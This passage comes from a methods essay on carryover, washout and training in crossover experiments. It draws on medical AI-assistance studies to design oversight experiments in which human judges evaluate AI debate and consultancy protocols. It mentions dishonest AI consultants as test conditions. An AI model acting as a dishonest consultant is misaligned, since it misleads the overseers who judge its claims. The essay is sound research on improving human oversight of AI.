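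Researchers who use a fixed order have to choose between these risks. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, physicians worked with AI first and without it three weeks later. The researchers reasoned that any remaining familiarity would help the unaided session, making them less likely to exaggerate the AI's benefit. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the unaided condition always came first so that the AI could not affect it. Sessions were 113.8 days apart on average. If each of the four conditions took one session, almost a year passed between the first and the last, long enough for radiologists to change how they read X-rays.

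### A test for carryover after 28 days

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had high-school students with no medical training look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI classifier and once without, in randomised order and 28 days apart. They detected no carryover (*p* = 0.554). The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% against the images' original labels, but the benefit was smaller and not significant when radiologists regraded the images and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

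This doesn't show that 28 days was enough. Judging from the precision of the main result, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a carryover gap only if the gap was at least about nine percentage points, nearly twice the AI's measured benefit.

The wait may also have caused some participants to miss the second session. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 17 missed it because of illness or scheduling conflicts (seven of the 34 who started without AI and ten of the 34 who started with it). An oversight experiment with 20 trained judges would have a serious problem if it lost a quarter of them.

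### Learning that outlasts the gap

People can retain what they learn from an AI system after they stop using it. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices who had AI assistance during training were later more accurate, both with AI and without it. In the second, AI assistance during earlier diagnostic work improved novices' later unaided work.

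Carryover can also lower later performance. He et al. describe earlier research in which students who had used GPT to get complete solutions to maths problems did worse once they lost access to it. They suggest that people learn when AI helps them see how the evidence leads to the answer, but not when it lets them skip that step.

Debate may teach judges what to ask a consultant, but the opposing debater does the questioning for them, so judges who have only seen debates may have had little practice asking questions themselves.

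Feedback makes lasting carryover more likely. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 32 pathology professionals examined 48 images without AI, then received personal reports showing which answers they had got wrong. Three months later, they examined the images again with AI. They may have forgotten most of the images by then, but they could still have been avoiding mistakes they had learned about from the reports. Because the unaided stage always came first, any such improvement would be counted as a benefit of the AI.

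### Why the ChatGPT trial chose 21 days

Veras, Dyer and colleagues (2023), in *Usability and Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots (ChatGPT) for Health Sciences Students*, planned a crossover trial with 50 students. Each student would complete one assignment with ChatGPT and another with ordinary web tools, in random order. The crossover would give everyone the same learning opportunities. They would have six days for each assignment, with a 21-day washout in between.

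Veras and colleagues acknowledge limited evidence for any particular washout length, and mention the convention of five half-lives for drugs. They hoped that 21 days would weaken students' memory of the first assignment and any other lingering effects. They also chose a different topic of similar difficulty for the second assignment, so that students couldn't easily reuse details from the first.

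Changing the topic limits carryover from remembered facts more reliably than waiting does, because facts about the first topic are less useful for the second, even to a student who remembers them perfectly. Neither measure removes general skills, so a student who learned from ChatGPT how to organise an assignment could still do so without it three weeks later.

The trial's main outcome also includes students' ratings of how usable the tools are. After using ChatGPT, a student may find ordinary web searches slow by comparison, and is unlikely to forget the contrast in 21 days. In a drug trial, patients stop taking the drug during the washout, but these students may keep using ChatGPT for other work.

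### Discarding the first answers

Researchers can also leave out the first results after each switch, which statisticians call an analytic washout. Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, describe it as a compromise for trials where stopping all treatment would harm participants. For example, researchers might ignore results from the first day of a week-long treatment, or give early results less weight. This saves time when the old treatment wears off while the new one takes effect.

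In an oversight experiment, an analytic washout could remove most of the effect of a habit that fades quickly. Suppose judges who switch from debate to consultancy initially trust unchallenged claims too much. This makes them 12 percentage points less accurate on the first question, and the effect halves with each question after that. Over a block of 12 questions, the habit lowers their average accuracy by two points. If the researchers discard the first three answers, it lowers the average of the other nine by only a third of a point.

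The result depends on how quickly the habit fades. If the effect shrinks by only a tenth with each question, it lowers the average by 7.2 points over the whole block and by 6.0 points after the researchers discard three answers. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, warn that an analytic washout relies on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

Plotting accuracy after the switch may not reveal when carryover has ended. With 20 judges, accuracy on each question would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, which would hide most changes. Even with thousands of judges, a flat line could mean either that carryover has ended or that it is permanent.

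Discarding the first answers after a switch also works better when judges use each protocol for a long block of questions than when the protocols are mixed together. If debates and consultancies come in random order, about half of the questions follow a switch, so discarding even one answer after each switch would lose about half of the data.

### What these measures do for debate and consultancy

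A washout in a radiology study mostly protects against memory of particular scans. Oversight experiments can avoid the problem by giving each judge a new story for every question and rotating the questions between protocols. Some medical researchers also avoid repeating cases. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases in four blocks of 15, with or without AI and with or without the patient's history. The blocks came in random order, and in this design no radiologist saw a case twice.

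New stories are especially useful for debate and consultancy because a plot about a Russian spy is probably easier to remember than an ordinary chest X-ray. The two-week recommendation is meant to help readers forget cases they will see again, so it has little relevance when researchers use new stories.

| What the judge carries over | New stories | A break | Discarding early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
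| Memory of a case | Removes it | Weakens it slowly | Doesn't help if the case comes up later |
| Fatigue | No effect | Probably removes most of it | Helps only if the judge recovers while working |
| A habit that fades with practice | No effect | May not help without practice | Helps if it fades quickly |
| A lasting strategy | No effect | Little effect | No effect |

A break of a day or two between blocks adds little time to the study and should relieve most fatigue. A break of several weeks is harder to justify. Judges might forget some of what they learned about questioning consultants, but they would also forget how to use the interface and how debates usually go. They would return partly practised, and the researchers wouldn't know how much each judge had forgotten.

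### Training judges in every protocol first

Researchers can instead train every judge in all the protocols before the test, as Khan and colleagues did. If judges have already learned most of what they can from debate and consultancy, the order of the protocols during the test should matter much less.

The training has to be long enough for this to work. Only five of the studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed reported any training beforehand. Two used four or five sample cases, and in another study participants used the software for at least 30 days. A few examples can teach people how to use an interface, but judges may need dozens of consultancies to learn how to question a consultant.

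Before the aneurysm study, readers saw five practice examples in which the AI was right, partly to build their trust in it. Practice with only honest consultants could make judges too trusting, so the practice questions should have the same mix of honest and dishonest consultants as the test.

Thorough training is expensive. If each judge practises on 40 debates and 40 consultancies, at 15 minutes each and the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, training costs $700 per judge, or $14,000 for 20 judges. A test of 36 questions would cost $315 per judge. All the judges can practise on the same 80 stories, but those stories can't appear in the test.

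The larger drawback is that training everyone in both protocols builds carryover into the result. In the earlier worked example, debate's pooled lead was seven points. With this training, every judge would have learned the strategy before the test, so debate would lead by only four points in both periods, and even the first-period comparison would no longer show the ten-point lead among newcomers.

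This matters if an organisation's judges will specialise in one protocol. The same $14,000 would instead pay to train two separate groups of 20 judges, with each judge practising on 40 questions under a single protocol. If scores vary as in the earlier 40-judge example, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for 20 judges trained and tested in both protocols. The separate groups would still give a more accurate estimate overall of one protocol's lead among specialists if training in both changed that lead by more than about 2.2 points.
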